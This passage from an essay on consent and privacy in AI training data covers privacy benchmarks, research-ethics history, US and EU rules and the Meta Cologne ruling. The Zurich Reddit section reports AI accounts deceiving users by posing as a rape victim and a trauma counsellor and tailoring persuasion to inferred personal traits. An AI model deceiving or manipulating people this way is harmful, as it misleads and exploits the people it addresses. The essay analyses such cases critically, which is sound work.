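Survey designers would also have to decide whose opinions count. The general public might accept training on patient forums because most people don't use one. Even if 70% of the forum's own members found it acceptable, a norm based on the majority's view would also apply to the other 30%, who could refuse for themselves under a consent rule. Gajavalli and colleagues prefer to ask about harms for this reason. They surveyed 400 students about 14 possible harms from AI that infers personal traits, in education or in hiring. Women, older participants and non-white participants were generally more worried than others, a difference that an average would hide. But the survey measured expected rather than actual harms, and a standard based only on harm does little to address objections to the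 copying itself.

### Whether models respect context

Brown and colleagues point out that a good friend keeps your secrets by knowing when not to repeat them, rather than by forgetting them. In 2022 they judged that language models were far from able to do this, and researchers have since built tests of this ability.

Mireshghallah's *From Black and White to Gray* describes two benchmarks that she helped create. ConfAIde, from 2023, starts with questions about how sensitive a fact is and ends with practical tasks. In one task, a model has to write Alice a summary of a meeting at which her colleagues also planned her surprise party. The summaries often reminded Alice to attend the party. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would have kept quiet, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. In about half of the errors, the model's response identified the information as private but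 revealed it anyway. Another 38% of the errors involved a false assumption that the recipient already knew.

The newer test, CIMemories, gives a model a stored profile of a user and a series of tasks. Only some facts in the profile are relevant to each task. A letter to a financial aid office about a change in income, for example, shouldn't mention the user's blood pressure medication. On a single task, GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld. Over 40 tasks, it revealed 9.6% of them at least once, and when the researchers ran every task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%.

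These figures suggest that the leaks are spread unevenly across tasks and facts. If every task carried the same independent 0.1% risk, 40 tasks would expose about 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 4%, of the facts, which is less than half the measured 9.6%. Some tasks must therefore be much riskier than the first. Five independent runs at 9.6% would expose about 40% of the facts, but the measured figure was 25%, so the model tends to leak the same facts again. Because the leaks are concentrated, a company could find the worst combinations of task and fact and fix those first.

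Mireshghallah argues that larger models and more training in mathematics and coding won't solve the problem, because questions about privacy often have no single correct answer that software can check. She notes that scores on the hardest part of ConfAIde have stayed roughly flat while scores in mathematics and coding have risen sharply. The flat scores are a reason for caution, but the newest model in her figures is GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. A low leak rate can also be misleading, because on CIMemories the models with the lowest rates often achieved them by withholding facts that the task required.

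Someone has to decide what the norms are before any such test can be scored. Leaving that decision to the models would be risky. Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu gave language models vignettes from earlier surveys of people and found that the answers varied between models and with the wording of the question.

The tests also cover only a model's output. A model that passed them all might keep the woman's seizures from the school, but a company she never meant to tell would still have received her post. A developer could reduce that problem by editing posts before training. Mireshghallah and her colleagues trained small models to remove or blur sensitive details, for example by replacing a drug's name and dose with "regular medication". They succeeded only 72.8% of the time, slightly more often than leading general-purpose models at 70.1%, and kept 98.8% of the material they were meant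 to leave alone. Someone also had to tell them which details were sensitive.

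## What did research ethics change after its consent failures?

Contextual integrity doesn't specify who should judge whether an information flow is acceptable. Since the 1970s, medical research has given this job to a committee that reviews each study before it starts. Governments set up these committees after scandals in which researchers never asked for consent, lied to people, or relied on a form too vague to mean much. Developers who collect training data have had similar problems, so the remedies may be worth copying.

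### Nuremberg and Tuskegee

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment included ten principles for experiments on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and the ninth lets the subject stop the experiment. The other eight bind the researcher even if every subject consents. For example, the experiment must promise results that society needs and that no other method could provide, and its risks must not exceed the importance of the problem.

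The Code had no body to enforce it. The US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men with untreated syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, in 1932 and continued for 25 years after the judgment. Its doctors told the men that they had "bad blood", let them think they were getting treatment, and kept them from penicillin after it became the standard cure. The study ended only when a whistleblower's story reached the newspapers in 1972.

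Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which established review boards at institutions that received federal money for research on people. The act also set up a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose their subjects fairly.

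Consent alone would not have made the Tuskegee study ethical. If the doctors had told the men everything, some might still have agreed because the study offered free meals and burial insurance. Even then, the doctors would have withheld a cure to learn very little, and they would have chosen poor Black men to bear the harm.

The Belmont principles became the foundation of the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), federal agencies first published the rule in 1991 and barely changed it until 2017. By then, much health research used stored samples and records from people the researchers never met.

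### Henrietta Lacks's cells

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who died later that year. The cells kept dividing in the laboratory, and scientists around the world have used them ever since under the name HeLa. Nobody had asked her permission to take them, and no rule at the time required it.

In March 2013, European researchers published the genome of a HeLa cell line online. It revealed genetic information about Henrietta Lacks's living descendants, who had not agreed to this either. The researchers took the data down after the family objected. That August, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the family agreed that scientists could apply for access to the genome and that family members would help review the applications. Lacks could no longer consent or refuse, so the agreement gave a say to the people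 whom the data could still affect.

Two years later, US agencies proposed requiring consent for nearly all research on human tissue and blood, even without a name attached, though a single broad permission would have been enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* reports that the treatment of these samples drew by far the most public comment of any part of the revision. Many researchers objected to the cost. Some also pointed out that laboratories would have to keep records linking each sample to a person to know who had agreed, which would make anonymous samples less anonymous.

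The agencies dropped the proposal from the final rule in January 2017 but added some duties to inform people. When researchers collect identifiable samples or data, the consent form must now state whether they might remove the names and reuse the material without asking again. Where relevant, it must also mention possible commercial profit and whole genome sequencing. But the rule still does not cover a researcher who receives leftover tumour tissue, with the patient's name removed, from a hospital, so federal research rules might not require anyone to ask Lacks for consent if she were a patient today.

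### The Havasupai blood samples

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. Many members believed the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe, but the consent form referred to "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and some of that work contradicted the Havasupai's account of their origins.

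The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 tribe members and returning the remaining blood. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the consent had been valid. The researchers could argue that the form's wording covered research on schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covered research on migration.

The harm also went beyond the people who gave blood. A finding about inbreeding or ancestry describes the whole tribe, including members who refused or were children at the time. Better consent forms would have helped only the donors. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for data about Indigenous peoples: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The second principle gives peoples, as well as individuals, authority over data about them. The revised Common Rule moves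 slightly in this direction by leaving in force any tribal law that gives research subjects additional protection.

### What the American rule requires now

The Common Rule relies on institutional review boards (IRBs). The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one who has no other connection with the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. Before approving a study, the board must check the arrangements for consent and find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that subjects are selected fairly, and that privacy is adequately protected where the study needs it. The institution's officials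 can stop a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected.

The 2017 revision added broad consent, meaning one permission that covers a range of future studies (45 CFR 46.116(d)). Suppose a hospital asks a patient for permission to keep her records for epilepsy research. The form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. It must also describe the data, whether the hospital might share it, what kinds of institution might use it, and how long they might use it, which can be indefinitely. If nobody will tell her about each study, the form must say so and add that she might have refused some of them. The agencies had planned to supply standard forms but left institutions to write their own (HHS, 2017).

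A board can also waive consent altogether if five conditions hold (46.116(f)). The research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or routine examinations. It must be impracticable to do the research without the waiver. If the research uses identifiable data, it must also be impracticable to do it with non-identifiable data. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Finally, the researchers must give subjects relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate.

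If someone refuses broad consent, no review board may later waive consent for the use of her identifiable data. This respects her decision, but it also gives institutions a reason not to ask, because a hospital that never asks for broad consent can still apply for a waiver covering all its patients. Even after a refusal, the hospital can remove the patient's name and use her records, because the rule does not cover data that researchers cannot readily link to a person.

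### Public data and long-range effects

Reuse of identifiable private information is exempt from most of the rule if the information is publicly available (46.104(d)(4)). Researchers may not need the exemption for a page on the open web, because the rule covers stored data only if it is private. Data is private, roughly, if people could reasonably expect that nobody would record it or make it public.

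The exemption has no condition about harm. A researcher who interviews the woman from the epilepsy forum about her seizures is exempt only if the notes don't readily identify her, if disclosing her answers could not reasonably damage such things as her job prospects or reputation, or if a board has checked the privacy arrangements. A researcher who copies the same facts from her public posts, under her real name, doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. This difference made some sense when public records were mostly documents such as court files and newspapers, but it makes less sense for a patient forum, where people disclose more than they would to an interviewer.

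Under another provision, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks (46.111(a)(2)). This limit is sensible because without it, a board could block a study of crime or welfare because it disliked the politics of the likely findings.

With AI, though, the harm often occurs in the application. A board reviewing a collection of face photographs could ask whether they were secure, but not whether the police would arrest the wrong people using the resulting software. It also could not easily consider the man in Viljoen's example, whom the police detain because a stranger shared pictures of the same tattoo, since he is not a subject of the research.

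Stanford University tried to fill this gap with a separate Ethics and Society Review. Researchers seeking grants from its AI institute had to describe their projects' risks to society and how they would reduce them, and the institute released the money only once a panel was satisfied. Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their projects. That is encouraging, although they were judging their own work and the influence could have been small. The panel's control over the money was probably important.

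### Helsinki and the European draft

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international code for medical research, is stricter about stored data than the Common Rule. Its October 2024 revision asks for consent to the collection, storage and foreseeable reuse of data that is identifiable or could become identifiable again. An ethics committee must approve the creation of any database meant for multiple, indefinite uses and monitor its use. If consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, researchers may use stored data only with a committee's approval. The revision also calls on researchers to involve communities before, during and after a study.

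The Declaration therefore requires someone else to examine the project when consent is impracticable, whereas AI developers usually treat impracticability as a reason to go ahead. But the Declaration addresses doctors and others in medical research, and it has legal force only where a country's law adopts it.

European data protection law also applies to companies. In April 2026 the EDPB proposed a six-factor test for which projects may use the GDPR's more lenient rules for science, in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). A project that meets all six factors would be presumed to be scientific research, and one that misses some would have to justify the label. A commercial developer training a general-purpose chatbot would probably fare on these factors as follows.

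| Factor | Training a commercial chatbot |
|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Probably meets it |
| Adherence to ethical standards | Doubtful without ethical review or any attention to consent |
| Verifiability and transparency | Usually fails if the data and methods are secret |
| Autonomy and independence | Doubtful if managers choose the questions and control publication |
| Aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing | Arguable, since a commercial aim is allowed but can't be the only one |
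| Potential to contribute to knowledge | Probably meets it |

The EDPB's example of AI research is much narrower. A start-up and a university study bias in generative models with foundation funding, submit the project to the university's ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper. They may also use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing does not qualify as research. Pre-training a chatbot seems to fall between these cases, and a developer could move closer to the first by publishing more and accepting outside review.

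The draft accepts broad consent, but not for "scientific research" in general. The consent must name an area, such as cancer medicine, or an expected result, such as better treatments. Because the consent is broad, researchers should keep people informed about individual projects so that they can withdraw. They should also consider safeguards such as an expiry date for the consent or an oversight body that includes a representative of the participants. If a new project falls outside the area, they must ask again. The EDPB calls asking separately about each project "dynamic consent". Under broad consent, the epilepsy forum could ask its members to allow "research on epilepsy", but a request to allow "AI training" would name a technique rather than a purpose.

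The draft also differs from the American rule on public posts. Under the GDPR, a researcher can use health data without explicit consent if the person has "manifestly" made it public. The EDPB would have researchers check that users knowingly chose to make their posts public, rather than leaving a default setting unchanged. In its example, psychologists collect health information from public profiles, replace the names with codes, tell the users through the platform and let them object. The woman's own post might therefore qualify, depending on the forum's settings, but her sister's account of her seizures would not, because posts by friends or relatives do not count.

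### Would a scraped dataset pass?

The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so a company that scrapes the epilepsy forum with its own money does not have to meet any of its conditions. The company could also argue that it is building a product rather than doing research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

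A university team with a federal grant would be covered in principle, but if the forum is open to everyone, the exemption for public information would probably release the team from review. If members had to log in, the team would need consent or a waiver. It could easily show that asking everyone was impracticable, but would have more trouble showing that it needed the members' identities, or that the waiver would not harm their welfare, given what an employer might do with a diagnosis. A board might reasonably waive consent for restaurant reviews but not for patients' posts.

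Removing usernames would be another way to avoid the rules, if nobody could then readily identify the members. That is much less certain now that AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested can cheaply identify some pseudonymous users. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine, at least every four years, what counts as identifiable, and to list techniques that can identify people. The Congressional Research Service raises re-identification by AI and the use of private information to develop AI as questions for policymakers.

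Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford anticipated much of this in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016). They objected that the proposed revision would largely exclude data science from review because so much of it uses public datasets. The old rules assumed that reusing public information adds little risk, but Metcalf and Crawford argued that the risk depends on what researchers do with it. In one of their cases, criminologists used a method for tracking criminals to link the locations of works by the anonymous artist Banksy to a named man. The locations were already public, but the analysis put new information about him into a scientific paper.

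Their argument is convincing for re-identification and inference. It is weaker for data that people published for everyone to use, where a review would often take time without protecting anyone. The exemption could instead depend on whether the new use reveals something that publication did not, or exposes people to a new risk.

### Datasets that came back off the web

The history of image datasets gives some idea of what earlier review might have prevented. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people. It had taken them from the web on the theory that the people were celebrities, though they included journalists and activists. The University of Washington later stopped distributing MegaFace. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, about 80 million small pictures, after researchers found that many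 carried racist and sexist labels. In 2023 the German non-profit LAION took down its index of more than five billion images because Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse material in it. (LAION released a cleaned version the next year.)

Consent was the main issue with the face datasets, but obtaining it would not have removed the labels from Tiny Images. Consent was irrelevant in LAION's case because a child can't validly agree to abuse or to the circulation of images of it. A reviewer who asked what was in the data might have caught the problems in both Tiny Images and LAION.

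In 2014, with a review board's approval, researchers at Duke University filmed more than 2,000 people walking across campus to make a dataset. Duke later found, however, that they had departed from the approved plan by filming outdoors and putting the data online without restrictions. The researchers took the data down in 2019. The board's conditions seem to have been sensible, but apparently nobody checked that the researchers followed them.

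Withdrawal came too late to have much effect. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers for *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021) and found that researchers were still using the Duke and Microsoft data, often through copies or new datasets made from them. As with a trained model, withdrawing the original does not remove what other people have already taken. This is probably the best practical argument for reviewing a dataset before its release.

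### Experiments on people who did not know

Copying someone's post is different from experimenting on them, but two experiments show how easily researchers can avoid review. In the first, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. The users' own posts then shifted very slightly in the same direction. Facebook and Cornell University researchers published the results in 2014 and wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy. Cornell's board had decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. Facebook, as a private company, was not bound by the Common Rule. No board reviewed the experiment, although each institution's position was defensible by itself.

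AI developers and universities could divide their work in the same way. If a company scrapes the data and a university analyses the model, the university may reasonably say it has no human subjects.

The second experiment did go to a committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. The forum's moderators described the experiment in a statement preserved as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). One model guessed users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that another could adapt its arguments to them. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit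 users, scrapped study after backlash*, the model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The moderators say that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The university told 404 Media that the committee had recommended changes, but that its decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and judged that the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

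In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that in reviewing the plan she would have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justified proceeding without consent. She would have required the researchers to tell people about the study as soon as possible and let them remove their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, under a rule first meant for rural communities. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admits that she might not have foreseen it.

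A developer could meet some of these conditions by telling a forum's members about the scraping and letting them withdraw before training starts. But most scrapers don't contact the forum, so they would fail both the duty to tell people and the duty to ask the community.

Communities also differ in which uses of their posts they object to. The r/ChangeMyView moderators cited OpenAI's study of persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, as the more ethical design. The moderators of r/schizophrenia took a different view of copying. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how British researchers analysed posts there about being diagnosed, removed identifying details and published a paper in 2024. The forum required researchers to get its moderators' approval, which these researchers had not sought. They retracted the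 paper after members complained.

The moderators then polled the users, who chose to keep the approval rule. The moderators also introduced a tag that let people opt out of research, but dropped it because nobody used it. Since members had just voted to keep the rule, the unused tag doesn't show that they didn't care. They may have preferred having the moderators check requests to protecting themselves individually.

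### Review boards for datasets

A review board could examine a planned dataset once, before anyone trains on it, and protect people who would never have seen a consent form. It could consider the woman's sister and the forum members who never replied. It could set conditions that no individual can negotiate, such as leaving out patient forums, limiting each person's influence on the model, or testing for memorization before release. Because one dataset may be used to train thousands of models, one good decision could prevent the same harm many times.

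Existing review boards have a mixed record. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) submitted the same observational study to the boards of 43 American veterans' clinics. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took a median of 286 days. Because the boards reached different decisions about the same study, at least some of them must have misjudged it. A developer facing boards like these might give up on a useful dataset or, more likely, collect the data somewhere that required no review.

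Inconsistency also helps developers who are willing to try several boards until one approves. If each board independently turned down a harmful dataset nine times in ten, a developer that tried ten boards would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of approval from at least one. The Common Rule limits this for federally funded studies that span several institutions by generally requiring a single board, which the funding agency must choose or accept. A system for datasets would need something similar, or at least a public register of refusals.

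Boards can also depend financially on the people they review. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office made up a surgical gel and a company to test it, then sent the testing plan to three commercial boards, which charge for their reviews. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. A board that an AI company appointed and paid would also be tempted to approve its client's projects, and the company could ignore the board's advice, as the researchers in Zurich seem to have done. The board would need the power to stop a project, members whom the company could not remove, and a way to check afterwards that the company had complied.

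Relatively few social scientists who use Reddit seem to seek ethics approval at all. Retraction Watch cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers mentioned a review board or anything similar. Even when an independent board does review a project, it may look for the wrong things. In *From Inside Ethics Review Boards*, Tapscott (2026) argues that ethics review came from biomedicine mostly unchanged and may miss other kinds of harm. Her co-author Morshed Mannan gives the example of a Rohingya refugee whom a signed consent form could endanger. A dataset board that copied this approach might focus on the wording of permissions and miss what a model could infer. In September, WHO (2026) published recommendations for ethics committees that review AI-related health research, but most training data is unrelated to health research.

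A board could not feasibly review every site in a web crawl, but it could approve broad classes of low-risk sources, such as encyclopaedias and official publications, and look closely at patient forums, private messages, children's images and data about small communities. It would still make mistakes and cause delays. But a delay of several months matters less for a dataset that people will use for years than for one small study, and, as the Duke and Microsoft datasets show, nobody can reliably recall a dataset after its release.

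## What are laws putting in consent's place?

Under European data protection law, a developer decides for itself whether it has a legal ground for scraping. No independent committee approves the training set in advance, though a regulator or court may check the decision later. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the regulators adopted in draft on 7 July for public consultation, explains how they think developers should decide. It covers private organisations that scrape other people's websites, or reuse data that someone else scraped, to train generative models. It does not cover what a company does with its own users' data.

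The EDPB writes that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis", because scrapers have no direct relationship with the people concerned and probably can't identify them all. It adds that neither putting personal data on an open page nor the absence of a robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping. That leaves legitimate interest, a legal basis that requires the developer to pass a test instead of getting consent.

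### The legitimate interest test

The developer has to meet three conditions. The first is a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. If a developer doesn't yet know what people will do with a general-purpose model, the EDPB recommends that it say why it is developing the model, such as for commercial or scientific purposes. A description as broad as "a commercial model for outside customers" would fit most leading chatbots, so the first condition will probably stop few projects.

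The second condition is necessity. The personal data must help achieve the aim, and there must be no equally effective but less intrusive way to do so. The EDPB suggests collecting from fewer sources, replacing names with codes, or using artificial data.

A developer can easily argue that it needs scraped text in general, since nobody has shown that openly licensed text alone can produce a model as good as today's best. It would struggle much more to show that it needs the epilepsy forum, because a leading model trained without that one site would be almost the same. But this is true of nearly every individual site, so whether the data counts as necessary depends on whether one considers a single site or the whole collection. The draft mostly deals with types of data and website, which is probably the only workable level.

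The third condition is a balancing test between the developer's interest and those of the people in the data. The EDPB counts those people's interest in controlling what they published, and the risk that they will censor themselves if they think a model could identify them. It gives more weight to sensitive data, children's data and collection on a very large scale. It also treats the difficulty of deleting anything from a trained model as a point against the developer, and so as a reason to doubt whether the training should happen at all. Under a consent rule, that difficulty matters mostly after someone withdraws consent.

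### Safeguards that tip the balance

If the balancing test goes against a developer, the developer can add safeguards and try again. It might leave out pages that require a login, publish a list of the sites it scraped, remove duplicates to reduce memorization, or let people opt out before collection begins. The EDPB says these safeguards should go beyond what the GDPR already requires. But it also describes leaving out risky sources as a way to meet the existing duty to collect no more than necessary, so a developer could get credit for something it had to do anyway.

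Two of the draft's examples show how much safeguards can matter. A company that gathers many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, and does nothing extra to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. In the second example, an organisation trains a text model only on freely accessible pages where the people concerned have "manifestly" made the content public. It leaves out works whose copyright holders object to mining, limits memorization and harmful output, helps people use their rights and lists its sources. The EDPB thinks this organisation could generally rely on legitimate interest.

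Most real projects fall somewhere between the two. The condition about who made the content public is especially hard to meet, because a crawler can detect that a page is public but not whether everyone described on it wanted it to be. The sister's account of the woman's seizures would not meet the condition, and neither would most news stories. A developer that applied it strictly would lose a large part of the web, so either the EDPB means it loosely or almost no developer fits its description.

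The opt-out list has a practical problem too. To use it, people have to give information that identifies them on the sites they used. The woman on the epilepsy forum could send the developer both her real name and her pseudonym, but that would reveal the link she was trying to hide. If she sent only the pseudonym, the developer couldn't tell whether the request came from her.

A developer must also tell people that it has their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's example of disproportionate effort, a developer collects 20 years of social media and forum pages without direct identifiers, and only has to post a notice on its website. In a contrasting example, a company takes two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, has their names and email addresses, and must write to each of them. The epilepsy forum could resemble either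 case, depending on whether members post in the open or behind a login. If they post in the open, the notice would be on the website of a company they may never have heard of.

### Reasonable expectations

The balancing test also depends on what people could reasonably expect. The developer should consider what kind of website the data came from, how public the post was, whether the site tried to keep crawlers out, who the person is and what relationship they have with the developer. These questions overlap a good deal with the ones Nissenbaum asks about an information flow. The EDPB also agrees with her that making something public isn't enough to make every reuse acceptable. People may know that others reuse what they post, it says, but they can't be assumed to expect this for every purpose and every kind of data.

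The two approaches differ in what a company can change. In one of the draft's examples, someone uploads their data to an open platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells users it may happen. That person can reasonably expect developers to train on the data. In the next example, the platform blocks crawlers and states that nobody may use its users' data for AI, so the person can't reasonably expect it. The person and the upload could be identical in both cases, since the examples differ only in what the platform did and announced.

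The EDPB says elsewhere that giving people the required information does not by itself make a use expected. The first example weakens this useful limit, because the platform there adds little to its notice beyond being open. If the epilepsy forum added a line to its terms saying that AI companies may copy posts, its members' expectations might shift in the developer's favour. But the norm that patients write for other patients would not change, so under contextual integrity, the copying would still depart from it, at least until members got used to the copying.

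Ignorance can also work against people. The EDPB says that a website's technical barriers make scraping less expected if users are aware of them. Few members of a patient forum have ever looked at its robots.txt file, so, read literally, this gives them a weaker claim that they didn't expect scraping than a programmer who reads the file. However, the EDPB separately tells developers to leave out sites that clearly object.

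There is a case for giving notice this much weight, because someone who learns that a platform allows scraping can post elsewhere, and courts need some evidence of what people expected. But that case assumes that people read the notice and have somewhere else to go, the same assumptions that failed under notice and consent.

### Meta's posts in Cologne

A German court had already applied the test to Meta. In April 2025 the company announced that it would train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop it. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

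The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. In the balancing test, they relied on several facts. Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find. It said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It had told users about the plan, and users could object or make their posts private.

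The court accepted that people who posted before Meta disclosed its plans in mid-2024 could not have expected this use, but it still found that Meta's interest prevailed, partly because these users could object. The announcement itself gave people who posted later reason to expect the use. The chance to object did not help users who missed the announcement, had died, or had lost access to an old account.

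The court had more difficulty with sensitive data. For facts that users had published about their own health, it could rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. For what users had written about others, it held in effect that the ban on processing sensitive data applies only once the person described asks for removal. So if the woman's sister had written about the seizures in a public Facebook post, Meta could have trained on it until the woman found out and asked for its removal.

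The court ruled in urgent proceedings after a summary examination, so its decision is not a final judgment on the merits. Most of the people involved also had accounts with Meta, and Meta had a way to notify them. A scraper has no such accounts or means of notice, so the facts that favoured Meta give much less support to a developer that copies the epilepsy forum without its members' knowledge.

### Health data that nobody meant to collect

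Even with a legitimate interest, a developer needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR to use sensitive data such as health information. No exception obviously covers scraping, yet any large crawl will pick up some of this data.

The EDPB looks for a way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. Google's crawlers also collect sensitive data without meaning to. The court held that the ban applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant acting when someone asked it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning may protect an AI developer if four conditions hold:

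- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
- The developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and never on purpose.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell in advance how much sensitive data the scraping will pick up.
- The developer takes the measures within its power to prevent the data from spreading.

Those measures apply throughout the model's life. Before collection, the developer should filter out sensitive data and avoid websites that by their nature contain it. After collection, it should delete any it finds, including when a person makes a plausible request. During development, it should test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and after release keep monitoring the model's output.

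On this reading, a developer should leave out a forum for people with epilepsy, since nobody collects health data from such a site by accident. This protects the woman more than any of the notice rules do, and she doesn't have to do anything. If she mentioned her seizures in a gardening thread, though, her post could count as incidental.

"Incidental" collection can still include a lot of data. The EDPB defines it as collection that the developer doesn't intend but that will happen to some extent despite its precautions. If a crawl contains ten million posts about people's health and a filter catches 99% of them, 100,000 remain. The developer knows that some posts will get through, even if it doesn't know which ones.

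The comparison with a search engine is also strained, since a search engine can quickly drop a link but a developer can't easily undo training. The EDPB seems aware of this, because it warns that the judgment is not a general exemption and asks developers to show that each condition applies.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to write much of this into law. Its Digital Omnibus, a package proposed in November 2025, would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. It also included an exception for leftover sensitive data, an unconditional right to object, and a narrower definition of personal data.

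The Council, which represents the member states, took months to settle its position. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that governments had explicitly opposed Article 88c, although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it on condition that it came with safeguards. By May, according to Tar and Newman (2026), new wording about legitimate interest had appeared in the next draft. In September it was still only in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law. On 21 October, the governments agreed on a position that put it back among the binding articles, as Article 88bis.

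According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company could use personal data to develop or run AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, but it would still have to pass the balancing test. Safeguards and the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR would apply whatever legal basis the company chose. Sensitive data could be in the training set only incidentally, and the company would have to delete any it found. If deletion weren't technically possible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

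The right to object is weaker than the one the Commission proposed, at least if the reference to Article 21 means the article as it now stands. Outside direct marketing, people must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. A patient who fears losing her job has a good reason, but someone who just doesn't want to help a chatbot company may not.

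Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), but their votes are a poor guide to opinion on consent. Germany complained that the Commission had made no impact assessment and that the package protected trade secrets too weakly, and it had earlier tried to exempt some organisations from the GDPR altogether. A partly different group of governments objected to the AI clause. According to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought the GDPR should not single out a particular technology.

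None of this is law yet. The European Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027, and it can't negotiate with the Council until it does. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

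### A gift or a clarification?

Noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it argues that a company's commercial interest would automatically outrank people's rights whenever the company processed data "in the context of AI". That data would include chats and posts from decades ago, and information about people who had never been customers. Noyb dismisses the promised safeguards because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures would apply even if the article didn't mention them.

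Noyb is right about the safeguards. But its claim that training would be automatically lawful goes further than the text as KIberblick describes it, because legitimate interest includes a balancing test, which would still apply. The main concern is how courts would apply that test, since a judge who reads in the GDPR itself that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI may hesitate to find that a particular company cannot.

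Two German lawyers, Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, see much less at stake. The Commission's version essentially confirms what already applies and doesn't solve companies' main data protection problems, according to their conclusions in beck-live's *Digital Omnibus*. That fits the Cologne ruling, which reached the same result without a new article. If they are right, both sides overrate the clause. The exception for sensitive data would matter more for the woman on the forum. Developers now have to stretch a judgment about search engines to cover leftover health data, and the omnibus would give them a specific exception.

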